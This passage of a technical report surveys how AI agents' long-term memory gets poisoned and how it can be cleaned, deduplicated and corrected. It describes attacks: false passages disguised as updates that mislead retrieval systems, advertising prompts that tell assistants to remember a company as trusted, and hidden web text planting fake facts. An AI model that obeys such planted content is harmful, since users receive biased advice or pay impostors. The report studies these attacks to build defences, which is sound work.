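A developer can also clean a poisoned memory with software and not leave the job to the agent. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, reports a test of seven such procedures on PurgeBench, a benchmark that plants 30 harmful entries in a store. Its score combines three measures:

score = [2 × removed × kept / (removed + kept)] × stayed gone

Here "removed" is the share of harmful entries the procedure removes, "kept" is the share of the store's usefulness that survives, and "stayed gone" measures how well the store resists the return of what the procedure removed. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of "removed" and "kept", so doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. A procedure that scored 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 on the three measures would have a total of 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.76.

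The best procedure deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. Content detectors from OWASP, a software security non-profit, scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing. They look for signs of injected commands and leaked secrets, but most of the planted entries read like ordinary facts. This agrees with Karunanidhi's result for screening entries as they are written to the store. Munirathinam concludes that the methods that work are provenance and rollback, which restores an earlier state of the store.

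Provenance helps here only if the recorded sources are correct, and PurgeBench tested the procedure on a store where most of them were. Munirathinam wrote both the benchmark and the software whose source field performed best, so an independent test would be valuable. Rolling back to May 31 would remove the impostor's June email, but also everything true that the assistant learned in June.

When a harmful instruction was planted inside an otherwise true entry from a trusted source, the only automatic procedures that removed it also destroyed good content. Suppose the assistant summarises a week of mail as "Halden delivers on Thursdays and has a new bank account," and the bank account claim is false. The assistant wrote the summary itself, so a purge of entries from outside sources would miss it, and deleting it would also lose the delivery day. Munirathinam's tool sets such entries aside for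 a person to review. To prevent them, the assistant would have to store the two claims as separate entries, each with its own source.

### When the planted text poses as a correction

The impostor presents the email about a new account as a correction. Companies do change banks, so an assistant that rejected all such emails would sometimes keep paying into closed accounts.

Korn measured how well this disguise works on retrieved documents. The test used 921 factual questions and a collection of Wikipedia passages in which an ordinary search found at least one passage with the right answer to each question. Korn added one false passage per question. In one version, the passage stated a wrong answer. In the other, which follows an earlier attack called CorruptRAG, it presented the right answer as outdated and the wrong one as the latest information.

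Four systems, all running on GPT-5 mini, answered the questions. The table covers only questions that a system had answered correctly before the attack and for which it retrieved the false passage.

| System | Misled by a plain false statement | Misled by a false update |
|---|---|---|
| One search, ten passages, one answer | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| An agent that can search again | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Ten models that each read one passage and then debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
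| A model that runs code to compare about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The false passage worked by claiming that many sources were out of date, which gave the model a reason to discount the other passages. The more passages agreed on the right answer, the better they fit that claim. With one search, the false passage was at most one of ten, so it couldn't outnumber the others as PoisonedRAG's could.

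The agent that could search again did much better, but the false update still misled it almost three times as often as the plain statement did. The disguise hardly affected the debating models, though in Korn's version they gave no definite answer to 41% of the questions even without an attack. The last system was the hardest to mislead. It may have compared the passages more carefully or benefited from having many more true ones, but Korn's test can't separate the two explanations. GPT-5 mini is older and smaller than the models in MemSecBench, so newer reader models may resist better.

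These were encyclopedia passages. An agent's memory gives the reader less to compare, since it may hold only one entry with Halden's old account and one with the new. As with the currency, a rule that the newest statement wins would help both the bookkeeper in April and the impostor in June, while a rule favouring the established entry would hinder both.

The assistant can escape this choice by checking with someone, and some arithmetic shows when that is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a correction is forged, L the loss if the assistant accepts a forgery, and c the cost of a check that always detects one. Accepting without a check costs p × L on average, so the check is worth making when

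p > c / L

Suppose a phone call to Halden costs the firm £20 in working time. The summer deliveries cost £17,000, so a call about the new bank account is worth making if the chance of forgery is above 0.12%, or about one in 850. If a false claim about the invoice currency would cost £50 to put right, a call about it is worth making only if the chance that the claim is false is above 40%. The assistant should therefore check nearly every change of bank details and accept most other corrections from people it knows.

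The security company Forcepoint proposed something similar in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. If a new entry contradicts an existing one, the software would hold the new entry until the user confirms it. It would also take special care with payment instructions, bank details and security contacts, whatever their source.

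This protects whichever entry arrived first. If the impostor's email had come before Halden's first genuine invoice, the assistant would have stored it because it contradicted nothing, then held back the real account details as suspicious. A user who confirms entries without checking them would leave the impostor's account in place, so the check has to use a source outside the memory, such as a phone number from the signed contract.

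### What attackers do outside the laboratory

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. The companies put the prompts behind buttons and links that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

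All of these were real businesses, not criminal groups, and one sold security products. Free tools make the method easy to adopt, and their promoters advertise it as a way to appear in AI answers more often. A biased recommendation can still do harm when someone asks for medical or financial advice and doesn't remember clicking a button weeks earlier.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the recommendation or whether anyone received worse advice. The company says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own Copilot. Every prompt it found openly asked the assistant to remember something, which is easy to search for. The count may therefore miss attacks that plant a plain false statement, as Karunanidhi did, because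 these are harder to find.

Researchers carried out many of the attacks that people describe as real. Dash and colleagues list "real-world incidents" involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. For Azure, they cite Microsoft's report on promotional prompts. The Bedrock case comes from researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes the Gemini case as a demonstration that planted instructions could persist from one session to the next. Such demonstrations prove that a product was vulnerable at the time, but not that anyone exploited the weakness against a real victim.

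Forcepoint's August threat model describes a hypothetical attack. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains a paragraph invisible to people. The paragraph names a company as the official provider of emergency bookings, and the assistant stores this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the company. TechRadar reports that researchers have demonstrated this type of attack on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

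Theft through a poisoned memory may be rare, or victims may not recognise it. Yang and colleagues expect attackers to take an interest in memory, partly because of a May 2026 report by the security company Socket about malware that spread through 34 software packages. A firm that paid an impostor would probably trace the loss to a forged email, as firms did before they had AI assistants. Unless someone also checked the assistant's memory, the false account details would still be there when the next invoice arrived.

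## Can counting sources instead of copies restore the balance?

Suppose write-back has again left the purchasing assistant with seven dollar entries, all from one misread price list, against the bookkeeper's single sentence about euros. A developer can try to make the seven count as one by removing copies, or by recording each entry's source and counting sources instead of entries.

### Removing copies by their wording

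The strictest method finds only exact copies. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and identical texts get the same code, so software can spot repeats by comparing codes. Changing one letter changes the code, so it helps to standardize the text first. *SLICE-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system that removes a date at the start of an entry, converts letters to lower case, and trims extra spaces and outer punctuation before comparing texts. This catches a sentence saved twice but misses a rewording such as "Halden bills us in USD".

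MinHash, a method for finding near-duplicates, also catches texts that share most of their words. It estimates their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together. It runs, say, 200 hash functions over the words of each text and keeps the lowest code from each function. For each function, the chance that two texts have the same lowest code equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches among the 200 estimates that similarity.

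| Compared with "Halden Paper invoices in dollars" | Words shared | Different words in total | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Halden Paper invoices in euros" | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| "Halden bills us in USD" | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

A threshold of 0.5 would remove the correction but keep the paraphrase of the error, and lowering it enough to remove the paraphrase would still remove the correction.

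Embeddings recognise paraphrases better, but they also place contradictory statements close together. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that filters out a new entry if its cosine similarity to an existing one reaches 0.92. A later clean-up suppresses the less salient entry in any pair above 0.95. The two sentences about scholarship funding in an earlier section, one of them negated, had a similarity of 0.98. If the negated sentence had been a correction, the first filter would have kept it out of the store.

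In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) report this problem in MemClaw, a memory service that groups of agents share. MemClaw checks for near-duplicates before it saves an entry and looks for contradictions only afterwards, so an entry rejected as a duplicate is never checked for contradictions. The team sent it 200 pairs of contradictory statements, and the duplicate check rejected 206 of the 400 statements. In the 90 pairs where both statements were saved, MemClaw marked the older one as outdated every time, within about six seconds.

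The danger to corrections is smaller than the 206 rejections suggest. Most of the rejected statements were exact repeats, partly because the test program had a limited number of wordings. MemClaw also rejected the first and second statements of a pair about equally often. If contradictions had been the main cause, it should have rejected the second statement more often.

### Checking for contradiction before merging

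A safer design asks whether two similar entries can both be true. *HEAMS* (2026) gives a language model a group of similar entries and has it choose one of four labels:

- *duplicate*, if keeping only one entry would lose nothing
- *conflict*, if a later entry replaces a value or the entries give incompatible current values
- *related*, if all can be true and each adds something
- *unrelated*, if they concern different subjects.

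When entries conflict, the model normally keeps the most recent one. Plans and conditional statements never count as conflicts, so "If Halden opens a US office, it will invoice in dollars" would not replace the euro entry.

*MELD* (2026), a set of rules for combining the memories of several agents, also compares the context in which each statement applies. Two statements that a firm must keep customer data for seven years merge if both apply in the EU, but stay separate if one applies in the EU and the other in the United States.

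When *SLICE-Mem* finds a duplicate, it keeps the earlier entry active and marks the later one redundant, but when a fact has changed, it keeps the later entry and marks the earlier one outdated. If its model wrongly labels the bookkeeper's correction a duplicate, the error stays active and the correction doesn't. This can be reversed, because both SLICE-Mem and MELD keep the text of the entries they set aside.

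Merging entries too readily can do more harm than merging too few. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), software gave each entry a key identifying the fact it concerned. Keys from fixed rules matched 81% of the entries that belonged together, and wrong merges removed the current answer to about 5% of the questions. Keys from four small language models matched at least 98%, but wrong merges removed the current answer to 28% to 34% of the questions.

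### Reranking for diversity

A developer can instead leave the store alone and thin out the search results. A common formula for this, *maximal marginal relevance*, picks entries one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest

λ × similarity to the question − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest entry already picked

where λ sets how much relevance counts against variety. In the invented embeddings from the start of the report, the question had a similarity of 0.89 to both the dollar entry and the euro entry. Those two entries also have a similarity of 0.89 to each other. Suppose the software has picked the dollar entry first.

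| Candidate for second place | Similarity to question | Similarity to dollar entry | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Halden Paper invoices in euros" | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| March summary | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| "The office lease runs until June" | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With λ = 0.5, the office lease takes second place because the correction looks like a repeat of the error. With λ = 0.7, the correction is selected. But a reworded copy of the error with the same two similarities would score exactly as high as the correction at every value of λ.

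### What an entry has to record

Two entries count as separate evidence only if they came from independent sources, and their wording doesn't show whether they did. If the bookkeeper and a clerk at Halden independently say "Halden Paper invoices in euros", the assistant has two pieces of evidence, but even deduplication that removes only identical entries would discard one.

The assistant therefore has to store the origin with the text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents can record their evidence, lists what each entry should carry: the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced it, a level of confidence and a history of changes. For three of the assistant's entries, the most important fields might look like this:

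| Field | January entry | March summary | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Halden's price list | The assistant's own summary | The bookkeeper |
| Parent entry | None | January entry | None |
| Time written | January | March | April |
| Verification | Unchecked | Unchecked | Checked against an invoice |
| Source family | Price list | Price list | Bookkeeper |

Software finds an entry's source family by following its parent links back to the first entry. The March summary links back to the January entry, so both belong to the price-list family. The clerk's statement would start a new family.

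The assistant needs to record the links to an entry's sources when it writes the entry. Otherwise, according to the survey, a later check can inspect only the text. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests a way to recover sources afterwards, in which a language model reads the whole conversation and names the one message that best establishes each stored memory. This method requires that the conversation still be available, and it suits facts stated outright better than conclusions drawn from several messages.

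Links between entries are easy to keep once they have been recorded. Margalit and colleagues stored 50 chains of four entries in MemClaw, with each entry naming its parent. MemClaw later returned every link and every author correctly, at about 0.3 seconds a step. The test program had written the links, so the result doesn't show that an agent would record the right ones.

### One place per source family

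Li and colleagues measured how write-back lets an old answer crowd out its correction. They also propose a remedy, the Family-Provenance-Authority method, which works in three stages between the search and the reader.

First, it picks one representative from each source family among the retrieved entries, taking the one with the highest

score = retrieval score + 0.35 × confidence + 0.80 × source reliability − 0.18 × ln(1 + writes + retrievals) − 4 if superseded

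An entry with seven writes and retrievals loses 0.18 × ln 8, or about 0.37, so the formula penalises the frequent use that other systems reward. The assistant's seven entries about dollars now share one place, which leaves room for the euro entry.

A single dollar entry could still mislead the reader, so the second stage checks whether a verified correction has replaced a family. If so, the method withholds the whole family from the reader but keeps it in the store. In the third stage, the method tells the reader to prefer verified current facts, then compares the draft answer with those facts and may substitute a short phrase from the verified entry.

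The method raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the reader and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. The share of cases in which DeepSeek gave the old answer fell from 10.6% to 2.8%. Half of the cases had no write-back, and DeepSeek already answered about 98% of those correctly, so the improvement must come mainly from the other half. Three simpler ways of reranking the same entries, including a trained ranker, reached about 86% accuracy.

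Li and colleagues then switched the parts on separately, with DeepSeek as the reader:

| Parts in use | Accuracy | Old answer given |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 0.106 |
| One entry per family | 0.651 | 0.095 |
| Withholding superseded families | 0.820 | 0.010 |
| Both of these | 0.637 | 0.012 |
| Both, plus the verified correction | 0.912 | 0.031 |
| All of these, plus the check of the answer | 0.920 | 0.028 |

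Counting each family once made the answers considerably worse. Li and colleagues explain that it can remove useful context along with the copies. Withholding superseded families nearly eliminated the old answer but did not raise accuracy, because a reader that stops answering "dollars" still needs a source for the correct answer, "euros". Nearly all of the gain came from supplying the verified correction.

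The headline result is less impressive because the verified correction contained the benchmark's right answer, so a program that simply copied the verified entry would have done very well. With CoM and LangMem, DeepSeek's accuracy rose by only about two points. The method reached 100% with A-MEM and Mem0, but Li and colleagues attribute those larger gains partly to the final check, which can insert a phrase from the verified entry.

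A further test varied the quality of the labels. With complete labels, accuracy rose from 0.604 to 0.629. With errors in the family labels, it rose from 0.599 to 0.630, which again suggests that grouping by family contributed little. When the correction was missing or unreliable, accuracy fell from 0.378 to 0.212, because the method could withhold the old entries with nothing to replace them. Li and colleagues sketched a fallback for this case but did not test it.

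The method can also lower accuracy when the model isn't repeating an old error. On travel planning, DeepSeek had never given the old answer, and withholding earlier entries lowered accuracy from 0.785 to 0.690. By contrast, the method raised accuracy from 0.610 to 0.870 on shopping questions and from 0.585 to 0.850 on medical questions.

The benchmark supplied each entry's family label and validity, which the assistant would have to produce itself. Its records would also need more than the single parent link that Li and colleagues use, because an entry like the February forecast for Halden's summer deliveries depends on a price, an exchange rate and a currency, which may come from three different families.

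### Losing track of who said what

Memory systems often fail to record who said what when they turn a conversation into entries. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GroupMemBench*, using long invented workplace chats with many participants. The right answer there can depend on who is asking, and two people's incompatible preferences can both be current. Many systems treat such preferences as a conflict and overwrite the older one.

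The best of five memory systems, Hindsight, answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. BM25 keyword search over the original messages reached 43.2%, ahead of the other four. On questions about decisions that had changed, no system exceeded 27.1%, and Mem0 scored 4.7%. These scores are low partly because the team accepted a question only if a simpler retrieval agent had failed to answer it. The memory systems also wrote their entries with GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. The comparison with BM25 is more informative than the scores themselves, since it suggests that rewriting the messages usually removed more than it added. For most wrong answers, the search had not found the message containing the evidence.

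Names alone aren't enough to tell sources apart. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* put ten conversations into one store, in which speakers from different conversations sometimes shared a name. For 54% of the questions about such a speaker, the reader received a fact from someone else's conversation. Filtering by the person the agent was talking to cut this to 30%. A firm could have the same trouble if two of its suppliers each had a clerk called Caroline.

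Even a correct source label may not be enough. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is it my preference?* that five memory systems could store another person's preference as the user's own, even though the post it came from correctly identified its publisher.

Several newer designs preserve more information about where entries came from. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) stores each speaker's exact words beside the entries derived from them. *MemCode* (2026) avoids merging statements from different speakers and links every merged entry to the ones it replaced. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) requires a reference to the evidence for every derived claim. These links let someone check an entry against what a person said, but the first attribution still has to be right, which SpeakerMem-R1 assumes. If the assistant files the impostor's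 email under "Halden Paper", every entry derived from it will have a complete but misleading record of its origin.

### When a source deserves to count more than once

Suppose the bookkeeper reads a different Halden invoice in each of three months and reports euros each time. She might be repeating the same mistake, but she has also looked at three separate documents, so counting her only once would discard some of that evidence.

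Shao and colleagues calculated weights for reports that are each right 65% of the time. These weights imply that counting a source only once discards evidence. Suppose two currencies start out equally likely and one person reports euros three times. The three reports make euros 74% likely if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and 86% likely if the errors are independent. Counting that person once gives 65% in both cases.

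The next table compares three simple rules when two sources each make three reports. It shows the average squared difference between the probability each rule gives and the exact probability, so 0 is perfect.

| Correlation within a source | Count every report | Count each source's earliest report | Give each source one vote, by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
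| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 (copies) | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

Counting only each source's earliest report is worse than counting every report, unless the reports from a source depend strongly on each other. Taking a majority vote within each source is better than keeping the earliest report whenever the reports are not pure copies. In an agent's memory, keeping the earliest report also discards corrections. If the bookkeeper says "dollars" in March and corrects herself in April, her vote still counts for "dollars".

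Shao and colleagues also instructed models to use only each source's earliest report. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been almost exactly right without help, followed the instruction perfectly, and their error for independent reports rose from nearly 0 to 0.044. The effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 varied because it tends to count dependent reports too heavily. Its error rose from 0.014 to 0.043 for independent reports but fell from 0.031 to 0.001 for copies. Telling models to count each source once can therefore help a weaker model and harm a stronger one on the same entries.

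A gentler note told the models that a copy adds nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. In tests of four models (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), it never raised the error by more than 0.0002. But it helped Haiku much less with copies, lowering the error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction.

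The purchasing assistant will seldom have the exact correlation, but parent links usually let it distinguish the two extremes, a copy and a new observation. A new invoice adds evidence, but a monthly summary derived from the January entry does not.

### What it costs to distrust outside sources

Provenance can also control an agent's actions. A *provenance gate* blocks consequential actions, such as payments, when entries from untrusted sources trigger them. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured how much this gate hinders ordinary work.

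The test simulated 60 sessions of an office assistant dealing with 20 invented companies. The user stated 20 details directly, such as an account number. Another 15 true details arrived only in outside documents, such as suppliers' emails, and 30 planted items arrived the same way. Motwani ran six models under three conditions. In the first, entries had no source labels. In the second, the model saw labels marking each entry as trusted or untrusted. In the third, software also enforced the labels by asking the user to confirm any untrusted value before the agent could act on it. Once the user confirmed a value, the software treated it as the user's own statement.

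The first three columns of figures show how often planted items succeeded. The last three come from runs without an attacker and show how many requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | Attacks, no labels | Attacks, labels | Attacks, enforced | Completed alone, no labels | Completed alone, labels | Completed alone, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
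| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were almost enough for four models but not for Llama or Terra. When a model had both a trusted and an untrusted entry available and used one, it always chose the trusted one. The labels failed mostly when the memory held no trusted entry. With enforcement, planted items succeeded only with Llama, and only because the simulated user approved one in ten false values.

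All six models completed 86% of requests alone under enforcement because of how Motwani built the test. Each of the 15 true outside details required one exchange with the user the first time an action used it, so 15 of the 105 requests (14%) needed the user. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts the agent relies on, not with how often it uses them. If Halden really changes banks, the assistant has to ask about the new account once and can then pay every later invoice without asking.

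Sonnet and Gemini did not act on untrusted entries and instead prompted the user for the value, on 12% and 13% of requests respectively. Llama never prompted the user, so the software requested confirmation about ten times per 100 requests. Confirming a value is probably less work for the user than supplying it, because the confirmation prompt shows the value and its source.

Some legitimate facts also disappeared. Untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions, so a supplier's true account number could be deleted before anyone needed it. Under enforcement, the right detail was missing for 1% to 7% of requests, depending on the model. In some of these cases, the model had never saved the detail. GPT-6 Luna, for instance, saved none of the eight true payment accounts it read in outside documents, though it saved nearly all the contact addresses.

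The cautious models asked the user more questions when labels were not enforced than when they were, because of how the memory merged entries. When the user supplied a detail, the next round of merging combined it with an untrusted entry on the same subject. The merged entry took the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date, so the model asked again. With Gemini, 80 of 155 exchanges concerned something the user had already said. Under enforcement, the software never merged trusted and untrusted entries, and the simulated user never had to supply the same detail twice.

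Other tests have found larger drawbacks. According to Motwani, one team reduced unauthorised actions by filtering memories by source, but legitimate actions also fell from 93% to 53%. In *Manufactured Confidence*, an instruction to distrust memory prevented wrong decisions about access rights only because the models then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was right. With an official directory as a second source, all three models tested decided correctly without asking anyone. The directory was always right, so the test doesn't show what happens when the second source is also out of date.

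Motwani's simulated user likewise always knew the right answer. But a busy bookkeeper might look up Halden's new account in the impostor's email and read it back to the assistant. The software would then store the false account as her own statement, which outranks every outside source and never expires.

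## Can a system find and replace the entry that a correction refers to?

The purchasing assistant has to work out from the bookkeeper's words which entry her correction replaces. For each new statement, it has to decide whether the statement concerns a fact already in memory and, if so, whether to overwrite the old entry, mark it as invalid or leave it alone.

### Recognising the same fact

Vector-store memories often start by comparing embeddings. If a new statement's similarity to a stored entry exceeds a threshold, the software treats the two as versions of one fact. It could instead look up the subject's name in a list. Murshed compared these methods and several others in StaleBench, a benchmark of changing facts from Wikidata.

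The table shows how often a search ranked the current version first after the store had overwritten any entries it identified as older versions. In the last column, later statements used a short form of the name, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

| Method of same-fact detection | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding threshold | 0.859 | 0.513 |
| Exact name | 0.972 | 0.169 |
| Language model | 0.846 | 0.459 |
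| Similar spelling | 0.968 | 0.714 |
| List of short names | 0.972 | 0.776 |
| Similar spelling, also used on the question | 0.989 | 0.831 |
| List of short names, also used on the question | 0.994 | 0.912 |
| Perfect detection, not used on the question | 0.979 | 0.827 |

Exact matching failed because "Ebrard" is not the name on the list, so the store saved the update as a new fact. It split 89% of the facts across more than one entry. The embedding threshold also lost much of its accuracy, since two statements about Ebrard resemble each other largely because they repeat his name. Both methods did worse than a store that made no attempt to recognise the same fact. That store kept everything, sorted the top two results by date, and scored 0.737 with short names.

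The spelling method breaks names into runs of three characters and calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. "Halden" has four runs (hal, ald, lde, den), and all four are among the ten in "Halden Paper", which gives 4/10 = 0.40. "Halden" and "Walden Books" share three runs out of 11, which gives 0.27. The software would match "Halden" to Halden Paper, but it would find no supplier's name in "the paper people". It also fails on nicknames, because nothing in the spelling connects "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. When Murshed used real short names and nicknames where they existed, the spelling method scored 0.780 and a complete list of those names scored 0.985. Murshed applied both methods to entries and questions.

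Matching names in the question helps because a question about "Marcelo Ebrard" may not resemble an entry that mentions only "Ebrard". The software identifies the subject of both and returns the newest entry about him. Matching names in the question alone, while keeping every old version, also scored 0.831, but the top five results contained both a current and an outdated version for 98% of the questions, compared with 3% when the store also overwrote old versions.

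Names were unusually informative in this test, because the 468 facts had 467 different subjects. Matching the name "Ebrard" practically identified the fact. The purchasing assistant, however, stores Halden's currency, bank account and delivery day, so it also has to determine which of them a statement concerns. If it matched on the name alone, "Halden delivers on Thursdays" would overwrite the currency.

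Murshed showed a language model, GLM-4.6, each new statement with the four most similar stored entries and asked which, if any, concerned the same fact. When the store already held the fact, the right entry was among the four 97% of the time with full names and 86% with short ones. The model still left 28% of the facts spread over several entries with full names and 52% with short ones, mostly because it failed to merge entries that belonged together. Unlike the spelling method, it had no list of names, and Murshed tried only one model and one prompt, so a better setup could score higher.

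Systems that have a model write a label for each fact can run into the same problem. In a test in *MoM*, a small model extracted facts from a list of 18,332 statements. A parser found 8,445 distinct facts in the list, but the memory ended with 13,420 records. On a shorter list, a later merging step reduced 346 records to 307, still more than the 239 facts the parser had found.

### Overwrite, mark or keep?

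Overwriting the old entry leaves only the corrected version for readers to find, but it also erases the history, so the assistant can't undo the change if it replaced the wrong entry. Marking the old entry as invalid is reversible, but it works only if later searches skip marked entries. Keeping both versions postpones the choice between them until someone asks a question.

Some developers prefer to keep everything because a lost fact seems worse than a repeated one. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) instructs its model to write to memory when in doubt, because "a missed fact can never be recovered, a near-duplicate is cheap". But near-duplicates can crowd out a correction, as earlier sections showed.

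In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) tested how hiding outdated statements affects a model's accuracy. Each question came with about ten stored statements, and software hid those labelled as outdated before the model answered. With correct labels, this raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points in three models. When Vinayaka replaced half of the labels at random, hiding the statements labelled as outdated lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

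Further runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 tested labeling errors that kept outdated facts separately from those that removed current ones. With 20% of the labels wrong, hiding still raised accuracy by 18 points when the errors kept outdated facts, but by less than 5 points, which could be chance, when they removed current facts. With 40% wrong, hiding raised accuracy by 11 points in the first case and lowered it by 3 in the second.

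These results suggest a rule for deciding when to hide an entry. Let q be the chance that the old entry is really out of date, K the harm from leaving an outdated entry in view, and D the harm from hiding a current one. Hiding is worthwhile on average when

q × K > (1 − q) × D, or q > D / (D + K)

If hiding a current entry does three times as much harm as showing an outdated one, the assistant should hide the January entry only if it is more than 75% sure that the entry is out of date.

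Vinayaka also tried showing GPT-4o mini every statement with a label for whether it was current. Correct labels raised accuracy by 16 points, but unreliable ones lowered it by 12, even though the right answer was always shown. A developer can first test hiding entries on a sample of questions, then hide them only if that improves the answers. Across six levels of label error, this procedure reached 65.5% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for always hiding entries and 56.9% for always showing everything without labels.

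Models often make the wrong choice when they have to decide how to resolve a conflict between entries. *FadeMem* (2026) reports that a language model chose the right resolution for 68.9% of 4,075 artificial conflicts. In an optional part of MEMOIR, Anand and colleagues have a model judge a pair of entries under three different prompts if their similarity is at least 0.85 and a simple word check finds signs of a contradiction. The software retires the older entry only if at least two of the judgments favour this. The team has not yet tested this method at scale.

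### What four memory systems do

Mem0, Graphiti, LangMem and ERASE each make these decisions differently. Murshed tested them on 150 facts from StaleBench, using his own version of ERASE based on its published description. Qwen2.5 14B answered from the top five entries, without dates. The model names in the table are those of the models that edited the memory, and Mem0 and Graphiti also used Qwen.

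| System | Current version first | Both versions in top five | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, short names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 0.1.118 | 57% | 59% | 72% | 50% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 48% | 95% | 63% | 58% |
| Graphiti, default search | 35% | 95% | 59% | 43% |
| Graphiti, valid entries first | 83% | 12% | 89% | 77% |
| LangMem with Qwen | 77% | 17% | 83% | 60% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 15% | 75% | 61% | 41% |
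| ERASE with Qwen | 86% | 10% | 87% | 81% |
| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 95% | 6% | 98% | 81% |
| Similarity search, everything kept | 46% | 97% | 57% | 43% |
| Similar spelling on entries and questions | 100% | 1% | 100% | 92% |

In Mem0's older design, a model compares each new fact with the most similar stored ones and decides whether to add it, update an entry, delete an entry or do nothing. *MEME* (2026) describes this kind of decision for the Mem0 version it tested. Murshed found it in release 0.1.118, which made 149 updates and 31 deletions while processing 329 statements. In release 2.0.11, the ordinary command for storing a statement only adds entries. The same 329 statements became 857 entries because the software also split statements into several facts. Updating an entry in this release requires a separate command and the entry's ID.

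The older release often updated entries badly. When Qwen selected an update, the software sometimes changed the entry's recorded source but left the outdated text in place. Judged by recorded source, the current version ranked first 91% of the time, but the text was current only 57% of the time. With GLM-4.6 and a prompt that allowed facts about anyone, the text was current 79% of the time. But a stronger model can do worse if it follows an unsuitable prompt more literally. Under Mem0's standard prompt, which asks for facts about the user, GLM-4.6 extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements.

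To isolate the effect of updating, Murshed gave the answering model only the oldest remaining entry about each subject. Qwen answered 35% of the questions correctly from the older release's entries and less than 1% from the newer release's. In Vinayaka's test, Mem0 2.0.11 answered 48% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for a model that saw all the candidate statements. This comparison is less direct because Mem0 also had to find the statements.

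Graphiti stores facts as links between names, such as a link from Sagan to his team. When a new statement contradicts a link, a model marks the old link with the time it became invalid. Graphiti did this for 157 of the 179 changes in Murshed's test, but its default search did not use the marks and often ranked an invalid link above a valid one. Putting valid links first raised the reader's accuracy from 59% to 89% without another model call. Graphiti has a search filter for validity, but a developer has to switch it on.

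Short names also caused trouble in Graphiti, which sometimes created a new record for "Ebrard" without connecting it to "Marcelo Ebrard". Facts that change repeatedly also cause errors. In *Fortunate Recall*, a Graphiti-based system gave outdated answers to 20% of the questions about facts with several versions, compared with 43% for a baseline without the system's added features.

LangMem gives a model each new statement along with similar stored memories, and the model returns entries to insert or change. Deletion is off by default. Qwen usually replaced the outdated value. GLM-4.6 instead combined many statements into short biographies, such as a list of a racer's teams from 2000 to 2021. These entries contain both current and old values, and the reader often picked a value that the test listed as neither current nor outdated. A quarter of the top entries mentioned years later than the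 data covered, so the model had added knowledge from its training. Some of these additions were true, but nobody had told the agent about them, and the benchmark counted only the value that was current in its data.

*ERASE* edits the old entries before adding the new one. The software retrieves the five nearest entries, and a model keeps, rewrites or deletes each. With GLM-4.6, it had the best result of the four methods. Qwen, the smaller model, also deleted facts about people whom the new statement did not mention. For 13% of the facts, no version remained in the search results. If the bookkeeper's remark about euros retrieved another supplier's bank details, a model like Qwen could delete those as well.

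Short names lowered ERASE's accuracy because the old entry was often not among the five that the model could edit. The simple spelling method outperformed all four systems, but it benefited from having a complete list of subjects and one fact for nearly every subject. The results also show why a test must record the software version, the editing model and the search settings.

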